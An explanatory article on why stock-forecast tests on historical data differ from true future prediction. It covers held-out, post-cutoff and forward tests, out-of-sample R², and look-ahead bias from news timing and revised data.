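# Out-of-sample evaluation of stock price forecasts: why testing against already-known data differs from true future prediction

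## What it means to test a stock forecast out of sample

Out-of-sample evaluation means judging a forecasting model on data that played no part in building it. Forecasters need this check because a model with enough adjustable parts will match the data used to build it, whether or not it can predict future prices. The test data can be old prices that the modeller set aside, or prices that did not yet exist when the modeller made the forecast. Both kinds of test are called out-of-sample, and readers often take success on old prices as evidence about future ones. Whether they are right to do so depends on how much information from after the forecast date could have influenced the test.

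### Returns, forecasts and benchmarks

Most models called price predictors in fact predict returns. A return is the percentage gain or loss on a stock over a period. An investor who buys a share at $50 and sells it a month later at $51 has earned 2%, or 2.5% if the company also paid a dividend of 25 cents. Prices make a poor target because they usually change very little from one day to the next compared with their level. Someone who always predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's is only 1% off if a $50 share closes at $50.50 the next day. A chart of such predictions would nearly match the chart of real prices, even though the predictions give no indication of whether the share will rise or fall.

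A stock forecast is usually a number for a later return, such as 1.5% over the coming month. If the share returns 2%, the error is half a percentage point. Judging whether that is good requires a benchmark, which is a simple forecast that anyone could have made. If the benchmark is the share's past average return of 0.8% a month, its error is 1.2 points, so the original forecast did better that month. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* applies three such benchmarks to the Dow Jones index (the past average, the last value, and the last value plus the past trend) and treats them as the standard that a new method has to beat. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, also recommends comparison with reasonable alternatives, and adds that evaluation should ideally take place in the situations where people will use the forecasts. For stocks, that means evaluating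 forecasts made before anyone knows the outcome.

Decision time is the moment at which a forecaster finalizes a forecast or places an order. A forecaster who does so at 6 p.m. on 31 January may use that day's closing price, but not the profit report that the company issues at 8 a.m. the next day. A test that includes the report anyway has look-ahead bias, which is distortion caused by information that was not available at decision time. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) states that performance estimates with this flaw fail to carry over to real trading.

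### From forecasts to trading results

An accurate forecast can still be useless to an investor, so many tests also simulate trades. A backtest simulates the trades a strategy would have made in the past and calculates what they would have earned. The online textbook chapter *Backtesting and Validation* gives a typical rule: at the end of each month, buy the 30% of stocks with the highest accounting value relative to their price, bet against the 30% with the lowest, hold for a month and repeat. A computer applies the rule to old prices, month by month. If an imaginary $100,000 grows to $112,000 over a simulated year, the backtest shows a return of 12%.

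A simulated 12% return looks the same on paper as a real one, so US regulators treat the two differently. In the Federal Register's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) classes backtests as hypothetical performance because the adviser applies a strategy to periods when no one was using it and can claim credit for decisions "optimized through hindsight". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission requires a printed warning beside simulated results. In *Advertising by Commodity Pool Operators, Commodity Trading Advisors, and the Principals Thereof* (2007), it declined to drop the warning for wealthy and experienced clients because it was not clear that even they could always recognize a simulated result without an explanation.

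Trading results also need a correction for risk, usually the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Suppose a portfolio earns 0.8% a month on average while Treasury bills pay 0.3%, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3%. The monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. Analysts multiply this by the square root of 12 to get a yearly figure of about 0.58, though the online note that gives this rule, *Sharpe Ratio* (2023), warns that practice is more complicated. William Sharpe designed the ratio to use expected returns, as Kidd (2011) explains in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*; the historical version, which uses past returns, came into use later. A backtest yields only the historical version, calculated from simulated returns.

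Even a high return for the risk can come without good forecasting, because it may come from factor exposure, a portfolio's tendency to move with the whole market or with a common style, such as buying recent winners. For example, a portfolio might earn 9% a year above the risk-free rate while the market earns 10% above it. If the portfolio tends to move 0.8% for every 1% move in the market, the market accounts for 8 of the 9 points. The remaining point is alpha, the average return left after removing what factor exposures explain. If half of that point came from leaning towards recent winners, alpha falls to half a point. An investor could have earned the other 8.5 points cheaply with an index fund and a simple rule for buying recent winners.

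### One rule and four tests

Suppose that in December 2026 an analyst finishes a rule for forecasting the share returns of 500 large US companies. At the end of each month, the rule forecasts each company's return for the next month from three numbers: the share's return over the past year, the latest reported profit relative to the share price, and a score from −1 to 1 that a language model gives to the month's news about the company. The rule multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The analyst chose the weights that worked best on data from 2001 to 2020. The language model has a training cutoff at the end of 2025, so its training text contains little or nothing from after that date.

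She can start with how well the rule fits the 240 months used to fit it. This in-sample result is weak evidence that the rule can forecast. If she had fitted 12 adjustable weights to only 12 monthly returns, she could normally have matched every return exactly and learned nothing about the thirteenth. For this reason, the forecasting textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns that errors on the fitting data are no reliable guide to the size of true forecast errors.

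A held-out test uses past data that the researcher withheld from the fitting. She freezes the model's weights, forecasts January 2021 from data up to December 2020, compares the forecast with what happened, and repeats this for each month through December 2025. This gives 60 months of returns that had no influence on the weights, although those returns were already known when she ran the test.

The language model must be tested separately on dates after its training cutoff. Here that leaves January to November 2026, 11 months whose outcomes are public but came too late to be in the model's training text. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of forecasting tests for AI research systems, similarly separates dates before a model's cutoff, dates after it with outcomes already known, and live forecasts.

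In a forward test, the analyst records live forecasts or orders before the outcomes exist. She stores a dated copy of the rule now. After the market closes on Thursday 31 December 2026, she records its 500 forecasts for January, then does the same at the end of each following month. By the end of 2027 she will have 12 months of results, one more than she got immediately from the post-cutoff test.

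### Three meanings of "out of sample"

Researchers use "out of sample" for the held-out test, the post-cutoff test and the forward test alike, which causes much confusion. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, use the term for dividing one existing data set into estimation and evaluation periods. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, puts "pseudo" in brackets before the term when he discusses comparing models this way. A single article can use the term for both historical and live tests. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, describe a strategy developed on data up to 1988 as "validated out of sample" on 1989 to 2015, but write a few pages later that "the only true out of sample is the live trading experience".

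*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a paper on backtests with language models, contrasts "in-sample" with "post-cutoff", so a date is in-sample if it falls within the period covered by the model's training text. By that usage, the analyst's results for 2021 to 2025 are in-sample, even though she never fitted a weight to them. An advertisement that the rule earned 12% a year "out of sample" could therefore refer to results for 2021–2025, results for most of 2026, or profits from actual trading.

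### Four questions that separate the tests

It is more useful to ask what each test guarantees.

| Test of the rule | Did every input exist at decision time? | Could the model or its maker have known the outcome? | Was the forecast fixed before any score was seen? | Could the trade have been made at the assumed price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to 2001–2020 | Only if the analyst checks | Yes: the outcomes set the weights | No | Unknown |
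| Held-out test, 2021–2025 | Only if the analyst checks | Yes, both could | Only if she never revised the rule after a score | Unknown |
| Post-cutoff test, January–November 2026 | Only if the analyst checks | The maker could; the language model could not from its training | Only if she never revised the rule after a score | Unknown |
| Forward test, 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, if the record is complete | Only real orders can show it |

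Establishing when an input became available is harder than it looks. Suppose a company reported a profit of $2.00 a share in February 2022 and corrected it to $1.60 a year later. Many databases keep only the corrected figure, so a test on 2022 would use a number that no investor had at the time. In the held-out and post-cutoff tests, the analyst has to find and undo every such case. The problem cannot arise in the forward test, because on 31 December 2026 she can enter only figures that exist that day.

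The returns of 2021–2025 did not influence the analyst's weights, but she lived through those years. She knows that US shares fell in 2022 and may have picked her three inputs partly because they would have helped. This is why Arnott and colleagues deny that any historical period is truly out of sample. The language model's training text also includes reports of what happened after the news it is scoring, so good results may come from sound reading of the news or from recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the two as indistinguishable in a backtest. Moving to 2026 removes that recall, provided the model cannot search the web for later pages. The true cutoff can be months earlier than the vendor reports, according to *FINCOSMOS* (2026), but that error would only make the analyst leave out some usable months. But she still remembers 2026 herself, so only a test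 on 2027 would rule out knowledge of the outcome entirely.

A held-out period can provide only one fair test. The course text *Model evaluation via Out-of-Sample (OOS)* tells students to pick their preferred model first and apply it to the withheld data a single time. If the rule does badly on 2021–2025, and the analyst halves the weight on the news score and retests it, the second result is partly a fit to those years. An outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell how many runs came before it. Recording forecasts in advance prevents this only if the record includes every rule, every month and every change. An analyst who files forecasts from 20 rules and publishes only the best one in December 2027 has chosen it after seeing the scores. The SEC raises the same concern about advisers who generate hundreds or thousands of model portfolios and advertise the winners.

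A forward test of forecasts leaves only the price of the trade open. The analyst's rule uses the closing price of 31 December, so she cannot also buy at that price. Her first chance to buy is at the opening on Monday 4 January, by which time the shares may have moved. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* therefore assumes in its backtests that shares are bought at the next opening price, with trading costs and a cap for liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price. Small errors in these assumptions matter. If the shares the rule picks beat the market by 0.4% a month, but buying them costs 0.25% and selling them another 0.25%, an investor who trades every month trails the market even though the forecast was right. The official warning in the US Code of Federal Regulations states that, because nobody executed the simulated trades, the results may allow too much or too little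 for a lack of liquidity.

The Federal Register release counts a model portfolio as hypothetical even when an adviser runs it in real time, because an adviser with no money at risk can manage it quite differently than one holding real money. A real order establishes the price, but only for the amount traded. If an order for $10,000 of shares goes through at the opening price, that is little evidence that an order for $100 million would too.

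## How a test on historical data is built and scored

The analyst's held-out test keeps one set of weights for five years. An investor using the rule would probably update the weights as new data came in. In a walk-forward test, the researcher imitates this by fitting the model to early data, forecasting the next period, then moving forward and repeating both steps.

### Moving forward through time

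Suppose the analyst wants to limit the size of her weights, because very large weights often reflect chance patterns, and she has five possible limits to choose from. She fits the rule to 2001–2010 once with each limit, forecasts the returns of 2011 and 2012 with all five versions, and keeps the limit that gives the smallest errors. Those two years are the validation period, which is used to choose settings. She then refits the weights to all of 2001–2012 with the chosen limit and forecasts each month of 2013. Only the errors from 2013 count towards the score, because the earlier years influenced either the weights or the limit.

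Next she moves every period forward by a year and forecasts 2014. Repeating this through 2025 gives her forecasts for 156 months from 13 sets of weights.

| Year to forecast | First fit, expanding window | First fit, rolling window | Validation period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2001–2010 | 2001–2010 | 2011–2012 |
| 2014 | 2001–2011 | 2002–2011 | 2012–2013 |
| 2025 | 2001–2022 | 2013–2022 | 2023–2024 |

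An expanding window always starts in 2001 and grows as each new year is added. A rolling window drops the oldest year each time, so its length stays fixed, here at ten years. The expanding window gives less noisy weights because it contains more data, while the rolling window adapts sooner if the link between the inputs and returns has changed. The analyst has to choose between them before seeing any test scores.

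Every step that depends on data has to be repeated at each refit, using only the data available by then. If she starts with 30 possible inputs and keeps the three that worked best over 2001–2025, her forecast for 2013 depends on returns from 2024, even if she fits the weights only on earlier data. The final score measures her procedure rather than any single set of weights. Her forecast for January 2026 would use a fourteenth set, which the test did not cover.

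### Why shuffled days inflate the score

In many machine-learning tasks, such as recognizing objects in photographs, researchers pick the test cases at random. This works if the cases are unrelated, but neighbouring days in the stock market are closely related. Suppose that every trading day a model forecasts a share's return over the next 20 trading days. Tuesday's and Wednesday's outcomes have 19 of their 20 days in common. The inputs are nearly identical too, since a share's return over the past year changes little overnight.

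If the researcher sets aside a random fifth of the days for testing, about 96% of the test days have at least one neighbouring day in the training data. A flexible model can then score well by finding the most similar training day and repeating its outcome. This wouldn't work in a real forecast made on a Wednesday, because the return over the 20 days after Tuesday isn't known yet.

Keeping the days in order removes most of this leak. But if the test period begins on 1 March, a 20-day return that starts in late February runs well into March, so training on it still leaks information from the test period. Purging means deleting the training days whose outcomes overlap with the test period. An embargo leaves out some further days next to the test period, because the inputs on either side of the boundary may still be very similar. Both matter especially in cross-validation, where the researcher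 divides the history into blocks and tests on each in turn while training on the others, because most test blocks then have training data on both sides. The gap has to suit the length of the forecast, since 20 days would do little for a model that forecasts returns over a year.

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), who work at the forecasting platform company Everesteer, show in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* how large the error from shuffling can be. They gave AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) historical data on futures contracts, with the names and dates hidden, and had them build models to forecast 20-day returns adjusted for volatility. In most runs, the agent tested its model on part of its training data and reported a score. The researchers then scored the model on four later years whose outcomes the agent never saw. The score was a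 rank correlation, where 0 means no relation between forecasts and outcomes and 1 means the forecasts put the outcomes in exactly the right order.

In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent withheld random days, it reported a score more than 0.2 above the forecasting model's score on the later years. Scores on the later years were typically a little over 0.1, so the reported scores were roughly three times too high. In the 115 runs that split the days by time, the median difference was −0.009. When the instructions required cross-validation in blocks with a gap, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. This was not a controlled experiment on splitting, because the agents usually chose the split themselves and some language models chose random days far more often than others. But a language model that builds weak forecasting models should get low scores on both tests, so weak forecasting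 models would not explain such a large gap between the two scores.

Even when data is split by time, a single test period can be unrepresentative of others. Everesteer's data also included a practice year between the training data and the four scored years. In the same runs, 96% of the models had negative scores on the practice year, while 98% had positive scores in all four years after it. In a separate experiment, Bencsik and colleagues let agents stake virtual money on their forecasts. Eight agents reacted to the practice year by reversing their models' forecasts, and 24 of the 25 stakes on reversed forecasts lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. A walk-forward test over many years is less likely to be decided by one unusual year.

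### Out-of-sample R²

A researcher who has collected the forecasts needs a score that compares them with a benchmark. For returns, a common choice is the out-of-sample R², the proportional reduction in squared forecast error compared with a simple benchmark, measured outside the fitting period. Much of the research that uses it tries to forecast the return on the whole US stock market, for which data go back to 1871. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, calculate it as follows:

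R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

Here rₜ is the return in month t, r̂ₜ is the model's forecast, and r̄ₜ is the average of all returns up to the month before. The symbol Σ means adding up the squared errors over all the months in the test.

For example, suppose the market's return averaged 1.0% over 20 months and a model then forecasts three more. The errors are in percentage points.

| Month | Return | Model's forecast | Running average | Model's squared error | Average's squared error |
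|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 3.61 | 4.41 |
| 2 | −1.1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | | 9.57 | 10.25 |

The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 9.57 / 10.25, or about 6.6%. A value of zero would mean that the model did no better than the running average, and a negative value would mean that it did worse. An ordinary in-sample R² cannot be negative for a regression with a constant term, because the plain average is always one of the possible fits.

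The average must be a running one because nobody in month 1 knew the average return for the whole test period. Campbell and Thompson start theirs with returns from 1871, even for a model whose data begin decades later. This gives the benchmark an advantage, but investors at the time had the same long record of returns.

### What an R² below 1% is worth

Even successful models of monthly market returns have a tiny out-of-sample R². One of Campbell and Thompson's predictors is the smoothed earnings–price ratio, which is the ten-year average of inflation-adjusted company profits divided by current share prices. Its monthly R² is 0.43% in their preferred version of the test. They argue that this number should be judged against the square of the market's Sharpe ratio.

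Their argument starts with an investor who divides money between shares and a risk-free asset, and who wants a high average return but dislikes variance. The best holding of shares for this investor is proportional to the expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by its variance. Without a forecast, the expected return is always the same, and the investor earns on average

S² / γ

above the risk-free rate. S is the market's Sharpe ratio and γ measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. With a forecast, the investor buys more shares when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low. The average return rises to

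(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²)).

When S² and R² are both small, the proportional gain is close to R² / S².

In Campbell and Thompson's data, the monthly Sharpe ratio of US shares from 1871 to 2005 was 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. A forecast with an R² of 0.43% therefore raises the investor's average return above the risk-free rate by about 36% (0.43 / 1.2). If the investor's risk aversion, γ, is 3, this excess return rises from about 0.39% to 0.53% a month, which adds about 1.7 percentage points a year.

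Part of that gain compensates the investor for taking more risk. The calculation also leaves out trading costs and assumes the investor knows how the predictor relates to returns. In a second calculation, Campbell and Thompson adjusted for the extra risk and limited shares to between 0% and 150% of the portfolio. Many of the forecasts were still worth half a percentage point a year or more, before trading costs.

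By the same arithmetic, a large R² should make an investor suspicious. A monthly R² of 5% would multiply the average return above the risk-free rate by more than five. If a formula that anyone could calculate had been that profitable, investors would probably have used it until the profit disappeared.

### Why nested models need an adjustment

Two models are nested if one is a special case of the other. The running average and a regression on the earnings–price ratio are nested, because the regression's forecast becomes the average if the weight on the ratio is zero. A simple comparison of their errors is therefore unfair to the regression, the larger model.

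If the ratio is useless, its true weight is zero. A regression on a limited sample will still almost never give a weight of exactly zero, so its forecasts will move around the running average, and these movements add to the squared error. A useless predictor therefore has an expected out-of-sample R² below zero. Campbell and Thompson credit this point to Todd Clark and Kenneth West, and note that even an R² of zero is some evidence, though weak, that returns are predictable.

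The Clark–West adjustment subtracts the squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's squared error. If the predictor is useless, noise in its estimated weight adds about this much to the model's squared error on average. In the three-month example, the forecasts differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 points, so their squares add up to 0.24. The model's total error falls from 9.57 to 9.33, and its lead over the running average grows from 0.68 to 0.92. With a longer test, the researcher would then check whether the average monthly lead is larger than chance could easily produce.

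The Clark–West adjustment helps test whether a predictor has any relation to returns. Campbell and Thompson leave it out because they want to know whether an investor would have made better forecasts by using the estimated regression, which the adjustment does not show. A model can pass the Clark–West test and still have a negative out-of-sample R², meaning that its forecasts were worse than the historical average. If an advertisement calls such a model's out-of-sample performance "statistically significant", a reader could easily think that its forecasts beat the average.

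### Testing the best-known predictors

By the early 2000s, most finance researchers believed they could partly predict the market's return from ratios such as dividends to prices. Welch and Goyal (2007) tested this belief in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* by applying the same methods to every predictor. They forecast the equity premium, the market's return minus a short-term interest rate, and compared each model's forecasts with the running average of past premiums. Their data ended in 2005 and went back as far as 1872 for some predictors. In the main version of the test, they began forecasting 20 years after each predictor's data began.

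Of 17 models fitted to yearly data, 12 were not statistically significant even in-sample. The other five were four models with one predictor each and a regression that combined most of the predictors. The table gives the results for the single-predictor models, which include a small penalty for the number of weights in each model.

| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
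|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting value of companies relative to price | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Business investment relative to existing capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net issues of shares relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a proportion of all new securities | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Only the last predictor had a significantly positive out-of-sample R², because of the years around the oil shock of 1973–1975. The regression with most of the predictors had the highest in-sample R² of the five, 13.8%, but an out-of-sample R² of −139%. It had too many weights to estimate reliably from a few decades of yearly returns.

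The inputs to a forecast must also be calculated only from data available at the time of the forecast. Another predictor measures how far consumption has departed from its usual relation to wealth and income, which a researcher must first estimate. With the relation estimated from the whole period, the predictor had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8%, even though Welch and Goyal fitted the forecasting regression only to past data. When they also estimated the relation from past data alone, the R² fell to −4.3%. An investor could not have achieved the first result, because calculating the predictor in 1980 would have required data from 2005.

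Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would have followed these regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, for example, profits were very high relative to share prices, which should predict high returns. But the regression gave this ratio a negative weight at the time, so it forecast that shares would do worse than the risk-free asset. They set a weight to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory, and a forecast to zero whenever it was negative. With both rules, seven of their predictors had a yearly out-of-sample R² of at least 2%, including all four that compare share prices with dividends, profits or accounting value.

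Campbell and Thompson then took the weights for these price ratios from a simple theory of share values instead of fitting them to past returns. Every monthly R² was now positive, between 0.24% and 0.97%. This method removes most of the noise from estimation, and the improvement is good evidence that the earlier poor results came partly from fitting weights to short samples. It is weaker evidence that an investor could have made these forecasts at the time, because the theory uses a growth formula taken from a 1962 publication and the forecasts begin in 1927.

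Other researchers kept the statistical approach but made the forecasts steadier. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction*, averaged the forecasts of many regressions and found significant gains over the historical average. Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, forecast the dividend yield, profit growth and the change in the price–earnings ratio separately, then added the three forecasts together. They report a monthly R² of nearly 1.6%. Against the squared Sharpe ratio of 1.2%, that would more than double an investor's average return above the risk-free rate.

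### The same test with newer data

*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021. It tested the original 17 variables and 29 more from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. So at most nine or ten of the 29 did well on both tests, even though the data included the years the original researchers had used to find them.

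Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, a draft with data to 2020, list the results variable by variable, and these are bleaker. Only 9 of the 29 newer variables and 4 of the 17 older ones were significant in-sample in at least one version of the test. Five of those 13 also had a significantly positive out-of-sample R²:

- accruals, the part of companies' reported profits that they have not received in cash
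- companies' cash flow
- growth in consumer spending
- the Treasury bill rate
- business investment relative to existing capital

Some of these successes depend on the set-up. Cash flow passed in one of two yearly versions but had an R² of −7.3% in the other. Investment relative to capital passed here on quarterly data but had failed the yearly test in the first study. Accruals did best, with a yearly R² of 12.5% or 16.7% depending on the version. Campbell and Thompson put the squared yearly Sharpe ratio of US shares at 11.8%, so either R² would at least roughly double an investor's average return. The size of that gain and the fact that accruals were the best of 46 candidates are both reasons for caution.

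### The case for in-sample tests

Some econometricians think these studies rely on the wrong kind of test. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that out-of-sample tests have less power than in-sample tests, meaning that they are less likely to detect a relation that exists. In-sample tests use all the data, while in out-of-sample tests researchers estimate the first forecasts from a short early period and score only the later years. If a predictor has worked the same way for 80 years, splitting those years loses information.

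Inoue and Kilian also deny that an out-of-sample test protects against data mining, here meaning trying many predictors and reporting the successful ones. A researcher can calculate the out-of-sample R² of 50 predictors as easily as the in-sample R², and publish the best. Diebold likewise prefers to choose between models by comparing them on the full sample, and considers it largely false that splitting the data prevents overfitting.

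Welch and Goyal accept that an in-sample test is more powerful if the model is correct and stable. Because an investor does not know whether it is, Welch and Goyal use the out-of-sample test as an additional check on predictors that have already passed in-sample. To measure the power of this check, they simulated returns that really could be predicted from accounting value relative to price, with a relation that never changed. The out-of-sample test detected the relation in 42% of all simulations, and in 67% of those where the in-sample test had already found it. They consider the second figure the relevant one because nobody would recommend a predictor that failed in-sample, but it still means that the out-of-sample test missed the relation in a third of those simulations.

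They also point to the timing of the failures. If a lack of data were the problem, forecasts should be poor at first and improve as the fitting period grows. The models in the study mostly did the opposite, with good forecasts early and bad ones late. When the predictor was accounting value relative to price, even the regression fitted to the whole period did worse than the average in 1976–2005, with an R² of −12.4%. Short samples cannot explain this, because that regression was fitted to data from every year, including those.

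Bad luck might still explain the predictors' late failures. In an earlier version of their paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, Campbell and Thompson found that even a variable that genuinely predicts returns with a stable weight is quite likely to do poorly out of sample for a long time. Thirty years of yearly returns are only 30 observations, and yearly returns vary widely. The late failures are therefore a good reason not to bet heavily on these predictors, but they do not prove that the relation never existed.

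### Choosing where the test begins

In an out-of-sample test, unlike an in-sample one, the researcher also chooses the date on which the forecasts begin. In the three-month example, the R² is 6.6% if the test starts in month 1, about −2% if it starts in month 2 and −96% if it starts in month 3. Hansen and Timmermann show that a researcher who tries several dates and reports the most favourable one will find predictability far too often where none exists. False findings are most likely when the evaluation period is short, because a few lucky months can dominate the score. A longer evaluation period gives the test more power but leaves less data for fitting the model before the first forecast.

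The choice of when forecasts begin affects the result for the only individual predictor that passed Welch and Goyal's yearly test, the proportion of newly issued securities that are shares. Its out-of-sample R² is 2.0% when the forecasts begin 20 years after its data begin and −1.0% when they begin in 1965, though a researcher could have defended either date.

Welch and Goyal deal with this partly by reporting results for more than one starting date. They also plot the model's lead over time. For each year they subtract the model's squared error from the running average's squared error and add the result to the total so far. The line rises in years when the model did better and falls when it did worse. In the three-month example it would go from 0.80 to 1.64 and then down to 0.68. A reader who prefers to start in month 3 can treat 1.64 as zero and see that the model did worse from there.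 The plot does not remove the choice of when the fitting data begin, which still affects the forecasts. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, instead look for statistical tests whose results do not depend on the split.

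## Future information that enters through the data

Splitting a data set by time keeps later information out of a forecast only if each figure is dated by when investors could first have known it. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) calls this date the figure's availability and distinguishes it from the reference time, which is the date the figure describes. A company's profit for 2021 has a reference time of 31 December 2021, but if the company publishes it on 10 February 2022, a backtest must not use it in forecasts made before then.

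Point-in-time data show what the records contained on each past date, because they keep later corrections and additions apart. For the company that reported a profit of $2.00 a share and later corrected it to $1.60, they might look like this:

| Year described | Available from | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 February 2021 | $1.80 |
| 2021 | 10 February 2022 | $2.00 |
| 2021 | 14 February 2023 | $1.60 |

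A backtest that simulates a forecast on 31 January 2022 ignores every row with a later availability date, so it uses $1.80. For a forecast one month later, it uses $2.00. A database that keeps one figure per year, filed under the year's last day, would supply $1.60 for both forecasts.

### News matched to the wrong price

A timing error as small as five minutes can let future information into a test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, shows this with a simple rule for trading on headlines about large US companies. The rule buys a stock and holds it for one day after a headline reports that the company beat profit estimates or raised its outlook. After a miss or a cut, it sells the stock short, which is a bet that the price will fall. Wang tested the rule in two ways on news from January to November 2026.

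The first way matches news to prices by calendar date, as many backtests do. The rule can then trade on a headline from 16:05 on Tuesday at Tuesday's closing price, which the market set at 16:00. The second way lets the rule use each headline only after its minute of publication and trades at the next opening price. The table gives the average return per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

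| | Matched by date, traded from close to close | Replayed by minute, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 32.0 (444 trades) | −6.7 (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines published after the close | 103.0 | −8.3 |

The 178 late headlines account for the entire profit. If each led to one trade, those trades earned about 18,300 basis points in total under the first method, while all 444 trades earned about 14,200. The other 266 trades would then have lost an average of about 15 basis points.

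Suppose a share closes at $100 and the company announces an excellent quarter five minutes later. The share opens the next morning at $103 and closes that day at $102.90. A backtest that uses the news to buy at the earlier $100 close records a gain of 2.9%, while one that buys at the $103 open records a loss of 0.1%. Only people who already owned the share before the announcement profited from the news.

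Most of the false profit comes from using a price set before the news came out. In another experiment, Wang let trading agents (language models that choose the trades) see the evening's headlines before deciding at the close, but their orders went through at the next opening price. Over the following five days, their decisions on shares with such headlines earned 0.00% relative to an index fund. Measured from the previous close, the same decisions seemed to earn 0.53%, although chance could explain even that. A researcher who always trades at the next available price is therefore fairly safe from this mistake.

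The size of the error depends on the kind of news. In Wang's data, 39% of headlines with new facts about earnings came out after the close, but only 1% of those about analysts' ratings did. After bad earnings news, the average next-day return in the direction of the news, relative to the index fund, was 0.79% with date matching and 0.08% with minute-by-minute replay. Date matching gave higher returns for every type of earnings and outlook news in all three years Wang examined (2020, 2022 and 2026), so the headline rule's result was not peculiar to 2026.

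Correcting the timing does not always remove the whole signal. Headline tone scores from the language model GPT-5.6 Luna had a rank correlation with the next day's returns of 0.050 under date matching and 0.021 under replay by minute. The lower correlation is still statistically significant, but the best-scoring shares changed so often that a trading cost of 2.7 basis points per purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain.

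The analyst with the monthly rule also uses a news score. She may include headlines published up to the moment she records her forecasts, but she must then measure the share's return from the next opening price. If a timestamp is unclear, she can follow Wang and assume the later time. She then treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day, and reads a time without a time zone as New York time. If that time was actually in UTC, which is several hours ahead of New York, the backtest uses the headline later than it appeared. Even an exact timestamp gives only the time a publisher released a headline, which may be before a subscriber could read it.

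### Company accounts that arrive weeks later

The same mistake can let a test use company accounts weeks too early. If the analyst's database files annual profits under 31 December, though most companies publish them in February, her simulated forecast for January would use profits that most companies had not yet reported. Share prices often jump when companies report high profits, so the rule would seem to predict returns even if it could not do so with the data available in January.

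Fonseca built this error into a strategy that used real company accounts. He recorded the strategy's decision on a given date, changed all the data that became available only after that date, and ran the strategy again. The decision changed, so it must have depended on figures that nobody had at the time. When he repeated the test with a version that used the publication dates, the decision stayed the same. Fonseca does not report how much profit the error would have added.

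If publication dates are missing, a researcher can assume that companies published their accounts after a long delay. The finance professor Kenneth French publishes a widely used data library through the Tuck School of Business. Its portfolios of small, large, cheap and expensive companies run from July to the following June and include only shares with a recorded market value for the previous December. A delay of about six months gives almost every company time to publish its accounts, but it also means the backtest ignores newer figures that investors had at the time.

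### Figures that change after publication

Even with the right publication date, a backtest can include future information if the figure itself has since been revised. Suppose a statistics office first reports that the economy grew by 2.0% in a quarter, then lowers the figure to −0.5% a year later. A trading strategy backtested on the revised figure would sell shares ahead of a recession that the official data did not yet show. *Noisy Factors* (Akey, Robertson and Simutin, 2024) cites several studies which found that such revisions are frequent and can change research conclusions.

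Restated company accounts can also leak future information. Fonseca's second version of his accounts strategy read the restated figures instead of the original ones, and altering the later data again changed the earlier decisions. He considers this one of the subtlest leaks in practice because the date on the record can be correct.

Akey and colleagues studied changes in data that finance researchers use to calculate alpha. French's library includes three return series named after him and Eugene Fama: the return on the market, the return on small companies minus that on large ones, and the return on cheap companies minus that on expensive ones, called the value factor. A company is cheap if its share price is low relative to its accounting value. The library recalculates past returns as its data and methods change, so the value factor's return for March 1995 depends on when a researcher downloads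 it.

Akey and colleagues compared archived copies of the library. Between the 2005 and 2006 copies, 98% of the monthly value returns differed, and the average difference was more than 2% at a yearly rate. Over the whole period up to June 2005, the value factor earned 0.6 percentage points a year more in the 2022 copy than in the 2005 copy, even though both copies were made after that period had ended.

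To find out why the factors had changed, Akey and colleagues ran a fixed program on archived versions of the raw data. If corrections to the raw data explained the changes, the program's results should have changed in the same way. Corrections explained about half of the variation for 1926 to 1963, but they were unrelated to the changes for later years, which Akey and colleagues attribute to revised methods. The library's page at the Tuck School of Business describes one such revision. The market return previously came from a ready-made index and now covers only companies incorporated in the United States. *Production of U.S. Rm-Rf, SMB, and HML* (Fama and French, 2023) also describes how corrected data and new rules have changed the factors.

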